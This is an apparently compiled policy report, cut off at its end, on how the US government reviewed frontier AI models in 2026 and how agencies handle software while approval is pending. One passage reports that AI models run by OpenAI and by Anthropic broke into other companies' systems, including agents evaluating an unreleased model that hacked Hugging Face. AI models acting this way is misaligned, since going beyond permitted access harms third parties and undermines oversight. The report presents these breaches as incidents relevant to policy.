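If the vendor had built the benefits department's assistant on Fable 5, caseworkers would have been left that Friday evening with either no assistant or one running on a different model, whose answers the department had not tested. When a review can lead to a model's withdrawal after release, every adopter has a reason to test a substitute in advance.

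### GPT-5.6, from 26 June to 9 July

OpenAI received a request rather than a comparable order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices, led by the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, wanted the company to start with a small group of partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

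The preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, the day after Axios reported that the administration had given the company a green light.

The government spent longer on the model than the 13 days of restricted access. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models on 12 June. Government involvement therefore lasted at least 27 days.

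Three separate instruments were in play that summer, and only one of them could compel a developer to do anything.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Framework under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Commerce Department | Two White House offices | Several agencies; the NSA's director designates models |
| Legal force | Binding export control | Request | Voluntary |
| When | Three days after release | Before release | Before release to trusted partners |
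| How long | 18 days until lifted | 13 days of limited access | Up to 30 days |

Export controls are legal limits on sharing technology with foreigners, and the government's power to impose them does not come from the June order. The order's promise not to create a licence therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls to restrict a model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of these controls over advanced models.

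### The framework finished in August

The administration met its 1 August deadline but did not publish the result. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The cyber test is classified. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

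The order does not classify the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality, security and the choice of trusted partners. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the administration would broadcast it to everyone. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was not known which models the framework covers or who may see it.

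Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended briefings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Employees' access would also be limited. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. Various officials would conduct the review, with no single agency in charge.

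Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Test results from a nearly finished model apply to what customers will receive, but each day of testing that late is more likely to delay the launch.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which include the Chinese systems that worry US officials most. Their developers would have been unlikely to join a voluntary arrangement anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for such models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without its developer's permission, but only after anyone could download the model.

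### Later models

No developer or agency appears to have published how long a government review took for any model released between September and early December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that in August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme.

The timing of GPT-6 Astra's release gives some indirect evidence of what happened. OpenAI released the model on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, and to paying customers within days. A full 30-day review before release would have had to begin by 4 August, the day the White House first presented the finished framework to companies. The government may have used a shorter window, started the review under the earlier informal arrangement, or not reviewed the model at all.

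OpenAI itself caused at least one delay to Astra, slowing the release to add safety testing after concluding that the model might reach its "critical" level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below that level. Astra still reached ordinary customers faster after its first launch than GPT-5.6 did, although OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This suggests that the checks had moved to before the launch, whether OpenAI or the government carried them out.

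### A safety check or a licence?

The case for intervening rests on the models' capabilities. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the government acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI's own results support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 scored 73.5%, against 74.2% for an earlier preview of Mythos. Some critics accept that a government may need to stop a release. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though through a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

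The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that several steps together amount to a licence, though no single one created it. Ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, which the think tank sees as an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a limit on its launch. Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree about the result. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had set up involuntary preapproval from the start.

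The timeline only partly supports the claim about a threat. OpenAI was already working with the administration before the Fable directive, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain why the cooperation began, though it may explain why the company accepted a restriction it disliked. Officials' language also fits the critics' description. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6.

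A formal licensing scheme would give developers more protection than they had in June. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit requirement that lacked a basis in statute, but a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. OIRA has a published deadline and a route of appeal, though both are weak, and FedRAMP publishes its requirements. By contrast, the letter Anthropic received did not identify the fault the company was supposed to fix.

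Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out bad motives. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. The center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in a civilian agency.

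### Who has seen the rules?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, and the White House later reviewed the finished version with a wider group of invited companies. Most smaller and open-source developers were not invited. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers.

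The advantage is probably small for now, because companies with less advanced models are unlikely to reach the threshold, but it will grow as they catch up. A company that knows the framework can prepare its secure hosting, access logs and staffing months ahead, while a newcomer may not learn what reviewers need until its model is ready to launch. Open models are excluded, so their developers avoid a possible delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

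The government has good reasons to keep the cyber threshold secret. Publishing the test would help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold and might show attackers which models to seek out. The government could still publish how a company submits a model, who reviews it, how long each step may take and how to dispute the outcome without revealing anything about the test.

### Did the reviews keep up?

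There were too few models to overload reviewers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched four models or model families with notable cyber abilities between 9 June and 3 September, an average of one every 29 days. If each spent the full 30 days with the government, reviewers would have about one to review at a time. Their workload would be much heavier if the NSA got access to "all" AI models, as one of its top officials wanted in August.

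The decisions also came while the models were still current. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after it previewed GPT-5.6, so the 13-day restriction lasted about a fifth of that time. A 90-day review, as in the May draft, would have lasted longer than the 69 days.

It is less clear whether the reviews caught serious faults. Pre-launch testing did not prevent the Fable jailbreak, and a release review could not have caught some of the summer's worst incidents. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by its own models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach to agents that were evaluating an unreleased model in May. A review that starts 30 days before launch comes too late for dangers that arise during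 development.

Missing expertise accounts for some of the delay, but the government did have people who could test safeguards. Even CAISI, with its small budget, tested two sets of Fable safeguards before the controls ended. These testers lacked an agreed way to judge the results. Anthropic pointed out that neither developers nor governments had a standard for how severe a jailbreak must be before anyone should act. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same things. An official with that scale and the test results might have settled the question in days, although Anthropic would also have needed time to build its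 new classifier.

Unsettled authority explains more of the delay. Anthropic dealt with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. If a release needs the consent of all of them, it takes as long as the slowest. Disputed rules at OIRA similarly waited for departments to agree while reviewers worked on other things. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order left unclear which organisations should do technical work, such as building the cyber test, and provided no new money for it. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the White House was still deciding in mid-August, after the framework was complete, what part NIST and CISA would play in evaluating models.

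### The proposal for federally funded assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are non-profit organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision, much as FedRAMP staff decide after an assessor's report. NIST would publish the first criteria for trusted partners.

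The centers already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so unlike FedRAMP's assessors, they would not depend on fees from the developers they judge. But they would be less independent of the government. Several rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to tell their sponsor that the threshold was wrong.

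The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. That is plausible for the testing, but in a 30-day window, the time an assessor spends writing a report leaves officials less time to agree on what it means. A written assessment might help them agree faster by giving them all the same evidence, but it would not determine whose agreement is needed. The June order names the official who decides which models qualify for early access, but it does not name anyone with the power to declare a review finished.

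## What do adopters do while they wait?

Some adopters go without a system until the review ends. Others use an unapproved service, build a substitute, describe their plans so that the review does not apply, or get temporary permission. Auditors, pollsters and reporters have documented these responses, but there is little evidence that slow reviews are the main cause. The history of one Microsoft product provides better evidence of one consequence, which is that reviewers find it very hard to refuse a system once departments depend on it.

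### Services without FedRAMP authorization

OMB gave agencies until June 2014 to start using FedRAMP for their cloud services, except private ones that run entirely inside federal facilities. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) surveyed 24 large agencies, and 15 admitted using services FedRAMP had not authorized. One used 90 such services, and the other 14 used 157 in total. Seven agencies used only authorized services, and two did not answer. Of the 47 vendors that replied, 31 said agencies had used their unauthorized services in fiscal year 2017, and one counted 30 such services.

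Officials from five agencies explained why they used services without FedRAMP authorization, and only one agency cited delay. Its vendor was taking so long to get through FedRAMP that the agency had signed its own authorization in the meantime. Two agencies said they could not find an authorized service that met their unusual needs. Another said vendors found compliance too expensive unless they expected enough federal customers. The fifth considered some of its services private, and so exempt, and had reviewed them itself. FedRAMP officials blamed agencies' misunderstandings of the programme and their shortage of resources. GAO added that OMB did not monitor compliance or hold agencies accountable for it.

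An agency that authorizes a service itself while waiting may review it badly. GAO examined ten systems that four agencies had taken through FedRAMP's process. Nine of the ten security plans lacked required information, and the agencies had fully summarized the results of their security tests for only three systems.

GAO looked at the subject again in 2024 and reported that nine of 23 agencies had told OMB they were using unauthorized services in late 2022. One of the nine was GSA, which runs FedRAMP. The true number was probably higher, because Veterans Affairs and the Treasury told GAO that they had used such services but were not among the nine. Their reasons included specialised needs and having used some services since before FedRAMP existed, but not delay. In September 2023, OMB and GSA designed a process for finding and following up such cases, but GAO still listed its recommendation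 on monitoring as open in March 2024.

### Staff with personal accounts

An agency usually has to sign a contract to use an unapproved cloud service, but an employee can open a chatbot in a browser. Staff use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved is called shadow AI, and several surveys have tried to measure it among public servants. KPMG (2025) surveyed public servants in Canada, and Thomson Reuters compared government professionals with those in other industries. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) covers 3,335 public servants in ten countries, and NZ Herald reported on a New Zealand union's survey of 900 members.

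| Survey | Whose answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Government professionals | About 27% use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned (34% across all industries) |
| KPMG | Canadian public servants who use AI at work | Half rely on publicly available tools |
| Public First | Enthusiastic AI users with poor access to workplace tools | 64% use personal logins, and 70% use AI for work without their manager knowing |
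| New Zealand union | Public servants | 94% said their use was self-initiated, and 58% had not heard what they must not upload |

The results differ mainly because the surveys asked different questions. Thomson Reuters asked most directly about shadow AI and got the lowest figure. KPMG's figure includes people whose employers may allow public tools. The New Zealand figure of 94% includes anyone who used AI by choice, even with an approved tool.

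Public First's figures describe only a subgroup, and the survey has other weaknesses. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored it. According to Public First's *Methodology*, respondents came from paid online panels, with about 300 in each country. The finding that poor access goes with personal logins is also partly circular, because Public First's access score takes into account whether people use workplace tools instead of personal ones. Anyone with a personal login therefore tends to score lower.

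The risk to the public is clearest when staff upload other people's records. In October 2025 the government of New South Wales, Australia, confirmed that in March a former contractor had uploaded personal data from a housing programme for flood victims to ChatGPT without authorization. It said up to 3,000 people might be affected. A caseworker who pasted a disability claimant's file into a personal chatbot account would cause the same kind of breach, and the benefits department might never find out.

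### Building a substitute

In June 2024 the US Air Force gave its staff NIPRGPT, a chatbot it had developed itself and named after the military's unclassified network. Staff could use a language model without a commercial chatbot account. The Air Force Research Laboratory called it an "experimental bridge" while the Air Force continued to explore commercial products. NIPRGPT still went through review and had its own ATO, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025).

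More than 80,000 people tried NIPRGPT, the Air Force's chatbot, in its first three months, and 700,000 across the Pentagon had used it by the time it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Army blocked it in April 2025 despite the Air Force's approval, citing concerns about cybersecurity and data governance. The Army had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting money on something they already sold.

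On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to the whole department, and the Air Force announced that it would close NIPRGPT. DefenseScoop reported that users would lose their chat histories and workspaces, that uploaded files would not transfer automatically, and that the Air Force had not provided an export tool. Staff had to copy out anything they needed. DefenseScoop also reported that the Coast Guard chose to keep improving its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton, while also using GenAI.mil.

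NIPRGPT lasted about 18 months, a reasonable time for an interim tool. The Air Force built it partly because it considered commercial products immature, so it was not purely a response to slow approval.

GSA's shared platform, USAi, lets staff get around reviewers in their own departments rather than central ones. A supporter quoted in GovCIO Media's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce* complained that departments' chief information officers were "dragging their feet" on authorizing ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and welcomed the central platform as a quicker route that bypassed them.

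### Changing the request

An adopter can also change its plans, or how it describes them, so that they no longer need review. OIRA reviews only significant rules, so an agency might split a costly rule into parts that each fall below $100 million, or issue guidance instead of a rule. In *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (2013), the legal scholar Jennifer Nou argued that agencies can make it harder for the White House to review and reverse their decisions by choosing a form of policy that OIRA is less likely to see, varying the quality of their cost-benefit analysis, timing their submissions carefully, or enlisting allies.

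The legal scholars Nina Mendelson and Jonathan Wiener responded to some of the alarm about such tactics in *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA* (2014). An agency has to deal with OIRA again on its next rule, so it has reason not to use tricks that OIRA can easily detect. They expected avoidance to be more common where detection is hard, and argued that a government should tolerate some avoidance if stopping it would do more harm than good. No one knows how common avoidance is, because a rule that never reaches OIRA does not appear in OIRA's records.

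By this reasoning, departments have more opportunity to avoid the rules on high-impact AI than to avoid OIRA, because they classify their own uses of AI. If caseworkers began asking a registered search tool who still qualified for a benefit, only the department's records would show it.

### Microsoft's GCC High

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365, which includes email and meeting software, for customers who handle sensitive government data. It spread before FedRAMP, the central review office, had finished reviewing it. Dudley and Burke (2026) reconstructed the review for ProPublica in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, using internal documents and interviews, several of them anonymous. They report that FedRAMP's backlog led many agencies to review products themselves, using FedRAMP's standards.

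The Justice Department did so for GCC High. Microsoft hired a third-party assessor, and the department evaluated the product itself. In early 2020 the department's deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's marketplace listed the product as "in process", and FedRAMP received the file for final review that April.

FedRAMP's reviewers could not verify how GCC High protected data as it moved between servers. They asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted and decrypted the data in each service. Microsoft said this was too hard, so the reviewers asked for a diagram of the email service alone. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out those details. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely provided such details. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft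 in the talks, said FedRAMP had no standard for such diagrams and called the requests a "rock fetching exercise".

A former reviewer said that both assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they too could not get the information for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would sign off on a product it could not fully vet.

In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. He wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with the company. That is about 12 weeks' work for one person, spread over three and a half years, so a shortage of reviewers explains little of the delay. FedRAMP spent most of the time waiting for answers, which it then considered incomplete.

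By then other agencies were using GCC High, having taken the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met federal standards. Defence contractors such as Boeing were using it too, because Microsoft marketed it as meeting those standards, which the Pentagon requires of cloud products its contractors use. Some contractors began to worry that they were breaking the rules, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP about the stalemate.

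Rogers, by then the Justice Department's chief information officer, took Microsoft's side at a meeting in December 2023 and criticised FedRAMP's work. Her department could not easily stop using the product, and if hackers got into it before FedRAMP approved it, she would be the official who had approved its use. Microsoft says she stands by the department's evaluation. It hired her in 2025 and says the job had no connection with the approval.

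A new FedRAMP director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and how promptly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". But it also warned in its summary that "not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H", and concluded that approval with conditions was better value.

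FedRAMP authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, four years and eight months after receiving the file. A cover report listed the deficiencies and warned agencies that the product carried unknown risks.

The next year, Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporters that Microsoft had used engineers based in China to service its government cloud systems, although the department bars non-US citizens from such work without a waiver. The security plan Microsoft had given the department did not mention these engineers. Microsoft says it told officials about the arrangement before 2020 and has met the conditions of its authorization. It has since ended the arrangement.

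### Why early use makes refusal costly

FedRAMP refused GCC High in 2023 and approved it in 2024, although it still could not see how most of the product worked. In an internal document written at the time, the team gave agencies' dependence on the product as a reason, which is better evidence than an explanation officials offered later. Dependence may not be the only reason, because the director had changed and FedRAMP was starting to relax the test it applied in final reviews.

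A simple calculation shows why dependence matters to a careful reviewer. Let *H* be the cost of a serious flaw, *p* the chance that the product has one, and *B* the benefit that departments would lose if they had to do without the product. Before anyone uses it, the reviewer should refuse if *p* × *H* is greater than *B*. Once departments have adopted it, refusal also costs *S*, the expense of moving their staff and files to something else. The reviewer should then refuse only if:

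*p* × *H* > *B* + *S*

Suppose a flaw in a product would cost $100 million, the product's benefit is $2 million, and moving off it after adoption would cost $8 million. Before adoption, a reviewer should refuse the product if the chance of a flaw is above 2%. After adoption, the threshold rises to 10%, because refusal would mean losing the benefit and paying to move. A product with a 5% chance of a serious flaw would therefore fail a review in the first year, before adoption, and pass in the fourth, after adoption, on the same evidence.

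The later decision is rational given the cost of moving. The mistake comes earlier, when departments take on that cost before anyone can estimate the risk. The GCC High reviewers were never able to estimate it, and one told Justice officials, "We can't even quantify the unknowns."

Early use also weakens the reviewer's bargaining position. A vendor without federal customers must answer the reviewer's questions to get any, but Microsoft already had customers, and one of them argued on its behalf. The delay still hurt Microsoft, which Bergin said could not yet sell the product at full speed, but the company could keep selling GCC High without producing the diagrams.

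Governments can still withdraw a product quickly if they have the power and the product is new. The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 came three days after release, when few customers could have depended on it. Departments that had used a model for three years would have far more to lose from its withdrawal.

Vendors have good reason to encourage early adoption of AI. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the cut-price AI tools that companies offered agencies in 2025 with the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered government customers a few years before, and warns that neither is really free. A low price attracts more users, which raises the eventual cost of leaving. SOFX's *Perplexity AI Unveils Secure Tools for Federal Workforce* (2025) reported that Perplexity launched a more secure version of its search engine for federal employees in September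 2025, and that the company noted many already relied on public tools. Will reported its full Class C certification 14 months later. The secured version was probably safer than the personal accounts it replaced, but staff could come to depend on it before FedRAMP had finished its review.

### Does delay cause workarounds?

Delay causes some of these workarounds. One agency told GAO so, and Dudley and Burke trace the agencies' own cloud reviews partly to FedRAMP's backlog. The evidence that delay causes shadow AI is much weaker. The surveys show that unapproved use is common, but not that those users were waiting for anything.

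Many employees may prefer the AI tools they use at home. TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* describes a survey by the technology company PagerDuty, in which two in three office professionals had knowingly used AI tools that company policy did not permit. Their companies provided AI, but not the kind they wanted. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, in which 59% of all respondents and 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools. These senior staff could most easily get a tool approved, so a long queue probably does not explain their behaviour. Neither survey was confined to government, where the rules and penalties are different.

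Others do not know the rules. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption* found that about two in five British public servants are unsure what they may use AI for, and 46% say their leaders do not give clear guidance. A Hoover Institution survey found that a quarter of civil servants used generative AI for work, and that use was running ahead of policy. Some may not realise they are using AI. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* points out that grammar checkers and report editors now contain it, and may send sensitive text to outside companies that no one has vetted.

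Some people would hide their AI use rather than ask for approval, even if approval took only a day. Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, reports Deloitte's finding that many workers keep quiet about AI because they fear managers will conclude it could do their jobs.

Of the explanations for unsanctioned use, the lack of an approved tool is the most closely related to delay, since a long review can cause it. But some people who lack tools don't use AI at work. In the organisations that Public First rated lowest for access, a third of those who used AI in their private lives never used it at work. In the Thomson Reuters survey, government professionals were also less likely than those in other industries to report using unsanctioned tools. Assuming that governments approve tools more slowly than companies do, one would expect the opposite if slow approval were the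 main cause of unsanctioned use. However, public servants might be more cautious, or less willing to admit to breaking rules.

Comparing unapproved use before and after an organisation introduced an approved tool would give better evidence. The Pentagon and GSA could have done this with GenAI.mil and USAi, but neither appears to have published a comparison. The closest evidence is GAO's counts of cloud services. In the 2019 report, 15 of the 22 agencies that answered used unauthorized services, and by late 2022 nine of 23 did. Between July 2019 and April 2023, the number of FedRAMP authorizations in use at large agencies rose from 926 to 1,478, but reviews were not getting faster. If the fall in unauthorized use is real, a wider choice of authorized services explains it better than review speed does.

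The difference between GAO's two figures may not be real. The first came from GAO's own survey, which did not name the agencies. The second came from agencies' reports to OMB, the office that enforces the requirement, and GAO said OMB had not ensured that those reports were complete.

Introducing an approved assistant in some departments before others would show more clearly how much it reduces the use of personal accounts. Suppose one department gives its staff an assistant in January, and the share using personal accounts falls from 30% to 18% by June. In a similar department that gets no assistant until July, the share falls from 28% to 26% over the same period. The assistant probably accounts for about ten of the 12 points. USAi already gives agencies real-time figures on their staff's use of the platform, and agencies could use network logs to count visits to public chatbots. Researchers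 would also need a survey, because the logs would miss staff who use their own phones.

That experiment would measure the effect of lacking a tool, not of waiting for approval. To isolate the effect of waiting, researchers would need the dates of each team's request and of the answer, so they could see whether unapproved use rises as a request gets older. They could also add a question to existing surveys about whether respondents or their teams asked for approval. Those who answer no cannot be reacting to a delay in their own request, although the queue's reputation may have put them off asking.

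### Trials and temporary approvals

Some early use is allowed. The Justice Department followed the rules when it approved GCC High before FedRAMP's final review, because a sponsor must sign first. OMB also lets departments waive some of the requirements for high-impact AI. Supporters of trials argue that some staff will use AI whatever the rules say, so a department should give them a tool it can monitor. Public First recommends governed test environments and explicit permission for low-risk work such as drafting and summarising. This is sound advice even if delay is not the main cause of shadow AI, because it also helps staff who lack a tool or are unsure of the rules.

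People with permission to use a tool can still put sensitive material into it. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. CISA blocked ChatGPT for most employees but said Gottumukkala had used it under an authorized temporary exception.

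A trial is safest when it limits the data, the number of users and the time. The benefits department could let 20 caseworkers test the assistant on closed claims for six months, with names removed, and have access end automatically unless the review had finished. If the reviewer refused the assistant, 20 people would have to change their habits, and no claimant's payment would depend on the assistant. In the earlier calculation, this keeps *S* close to zero, so a 5% chance of a serious flaw is still enough to justify refusal. The trial would also give the reviewer direct evidence of how the product behaves, which FedRAMP lacked for GCC High.

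The department would need to plan how to end the trial before starting it. Air Force staff who had kept important work only in NIPRGPT had to save it manually when the service closed, even though officials had described the service as temporary from the beginning. An automatic end date also does little if the official who wants the assistant can keep renewing the trial. Someone outside the project should have to approve any extension, after seeing how many people rely on the assistant by then.

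## Can one approval serve many departments?

One approval can cover whatever is the same in every department, such as the security of the vendor's servers. Federal law requires agencies to trust FedRAMP's security assessments, and agencies reuse them several hundred times a year. Each department must still accept the risk itself, and many repeat work that FedRAMP has already done. An AI assistant's accuracy and the way staff use its answers differ between departments, so one department's approval cannot cover them for another.

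### What the law presumes

Reciprocity means that one body accepts another's review instead of repeating it. The FedRAMP Authorization Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, made reciprocity the default for cloud security. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, an agency must check whether a service already has a FedRAMP authorization before starting one. If it does, the agency must use the existing assessment "to the extent practicable" and presume it is adequate for the agency's own authorization to operate (ATO).

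An agency can overcome the presumption if its head finds a "demonstrable need" for more security than FedRAMP required, or if the agency concludes that the existing file is "wholly or substantially deficient". If it then does more work and issues a new authorization, OMB requires it to record what was wrong with the old file and tell FedRAMP.

The presumption holds only while the vendor keeps up its security monitoring, and only for data no more sensitive than FedRAMP's assessment covered. If FedRAMP had certified the assistant's cloud service only for low-impact data, the benefits department could not presume it was safe for claimants' files. The presumption also extends to components, so if the vendor runs the assistant on a cloud platform with its own FedRAMP authorization, reviewers should presume the platform's assessment is adequate.

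Agencies share evidence, but each makes its own approval decision. FedRAMP officials told the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee, which advises GSA, that an agency does not simply adopt another agency's authorization to operate (ATO), according to GSA's *FSCAC July 27, 2026 public meeting agenda and minutes* (2026). FedRAMP's director decides only how much risk is acceptable for a listing.

Since July 2026, agencies have also had to notify FedRAMP when they ask a vendor for extra material, though they may freely ask questions about the existing file. They may not require a particular type or route of certification unless they can show a need for it.

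The Act expires after five years, so the presumption will lapse on 23 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. The advisory committee discussed renewal in July 2026 but made no recommendation. After a lapse, OMB could still tell agencies to reuse assessments, but this law would no longer support that instruction.

### How often agencies reuse an approval

FedRAMP counted 350 new reuse authorizations in fiscal year 2025. GAO's estimates of the cost of sponsoring a service mostly ran from $69,000 to $400,000. If each reuse replaced a review in that range, agencies would have saved between $24 million and $140 million, minus the cost of the reuse reviews. The actual saving is probably smaller, because some agencies would have gone without a service rather than sponsor it. Even so, the lower figure is more than twice FedRAMP's budget of about $10 million a year.

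The minutes from July 2026 give the fullest count of authorizations still in force.

| When FedRAMP certified the service | Services | Active agency ATOs | ATOs per service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the past five years | 374 | 1,255 | 3.4 |
| Earlier | 216 | 2,057 | 9.5 |
| All | 590 | 3,320 | 5.6 |

Some services have hundreds of ATOs, far above the average, while others have one or none. Older services have had more time to win customers, and they probably include the big cloud platforms that many other systems run on. ATOs accumulate slowly, which is a problem for AI because a vendor may replace the model underlying its service many times before nine agencies have authorized the service.

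The trend in reuse is uncertain. Recorded activity peaked in fiscal year 2024, stayed roughly level in 2025 and was much lower in 2026. GSA lists staff cuts, fewer contracts, the government shutdown and incomplete reporting by agencies as possible reasons. Older figures don't clarify the trend, because FedRAMP may have changed how it counts. *FedRAMP Reports Over 4K Reused Cloud Security Packages in FY 2022* (Edwards, 2022) gives totals of 2,864 for 2021 and 4,573 for 2022. These can't be separate annual counts, because they add up to more than the 6,004 ATOs on record by July 2026. If they are running totals, reuse grew by about 1,700 in 2022, far more than in 2025. Outsiders can no longer track reuse of individual services, because FedRAMP removed those figures from its public marketplace on 17 July 2026.

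### Why agencies review again

Authorizing officials risk more by accepting another department's assessment than by repeating it. If the assessment is bad and a breach follows, they are unlikely to be sued, but they could be blamed and lose their careers, whereas a second review only costs the vendor money and takes up agency staff time.

Auditors add to the pressure to repeat reviews. GSA's *FSCAC June 8, 2026 public meeting agenda and minutes* (2026) record one committee member's view that inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, are a major barrier to reusing approvals. If officials expect an inspector general to ask for the agency's own review of every security control, they will carry one out even if the law presumes that an existing approval is enough.

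Many agencies also have outdated rules. In July 2024, OMB gave them until January 2025 to align their policies with the presumption. In December 2025, FedRAMP's director told its board that most agencies had not updated their policies as the law required, and blamed FedRAMP for not giving them a clear starting point (FedRAMP (2025)).

Committee members also described practical obstacles. Agency staff copy data by hand from FedRAMP's documents into their own systems, and contractors who do this work have a reason to keep it going. Vendors, especially small ones, hesitate to object to an unnecessary review because they might lose the contract. By June 2026, fewer than a quarter of authorized vendors had adopted the new system, in which they notify agencies of changes instead of asking permission. FedRAMP's director suggested this was partly because agencies kept asking for the old procedure.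 As a result, most federal users were not yet getting the faster updates the reform promised.

Some second reviews are justified. The benefits department has to decide which case files the assistant may open, who can see its logs and whether its answers go into a claimant's record. A department that uses the same service to draft press releases does not face these decisions. But an agency can describe almost any repeat review as a response to its special circumstances.

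These explanations come from a committee's discussion, not from a study of duplicate agency reviews. One member, Rex Booth, questioned whether the data could show that reuse was too low, and suggested comparing agencies' inventories to find overlapping authorizations. That comparison would also show which explanation matters most.

### The Defense Department and Texas

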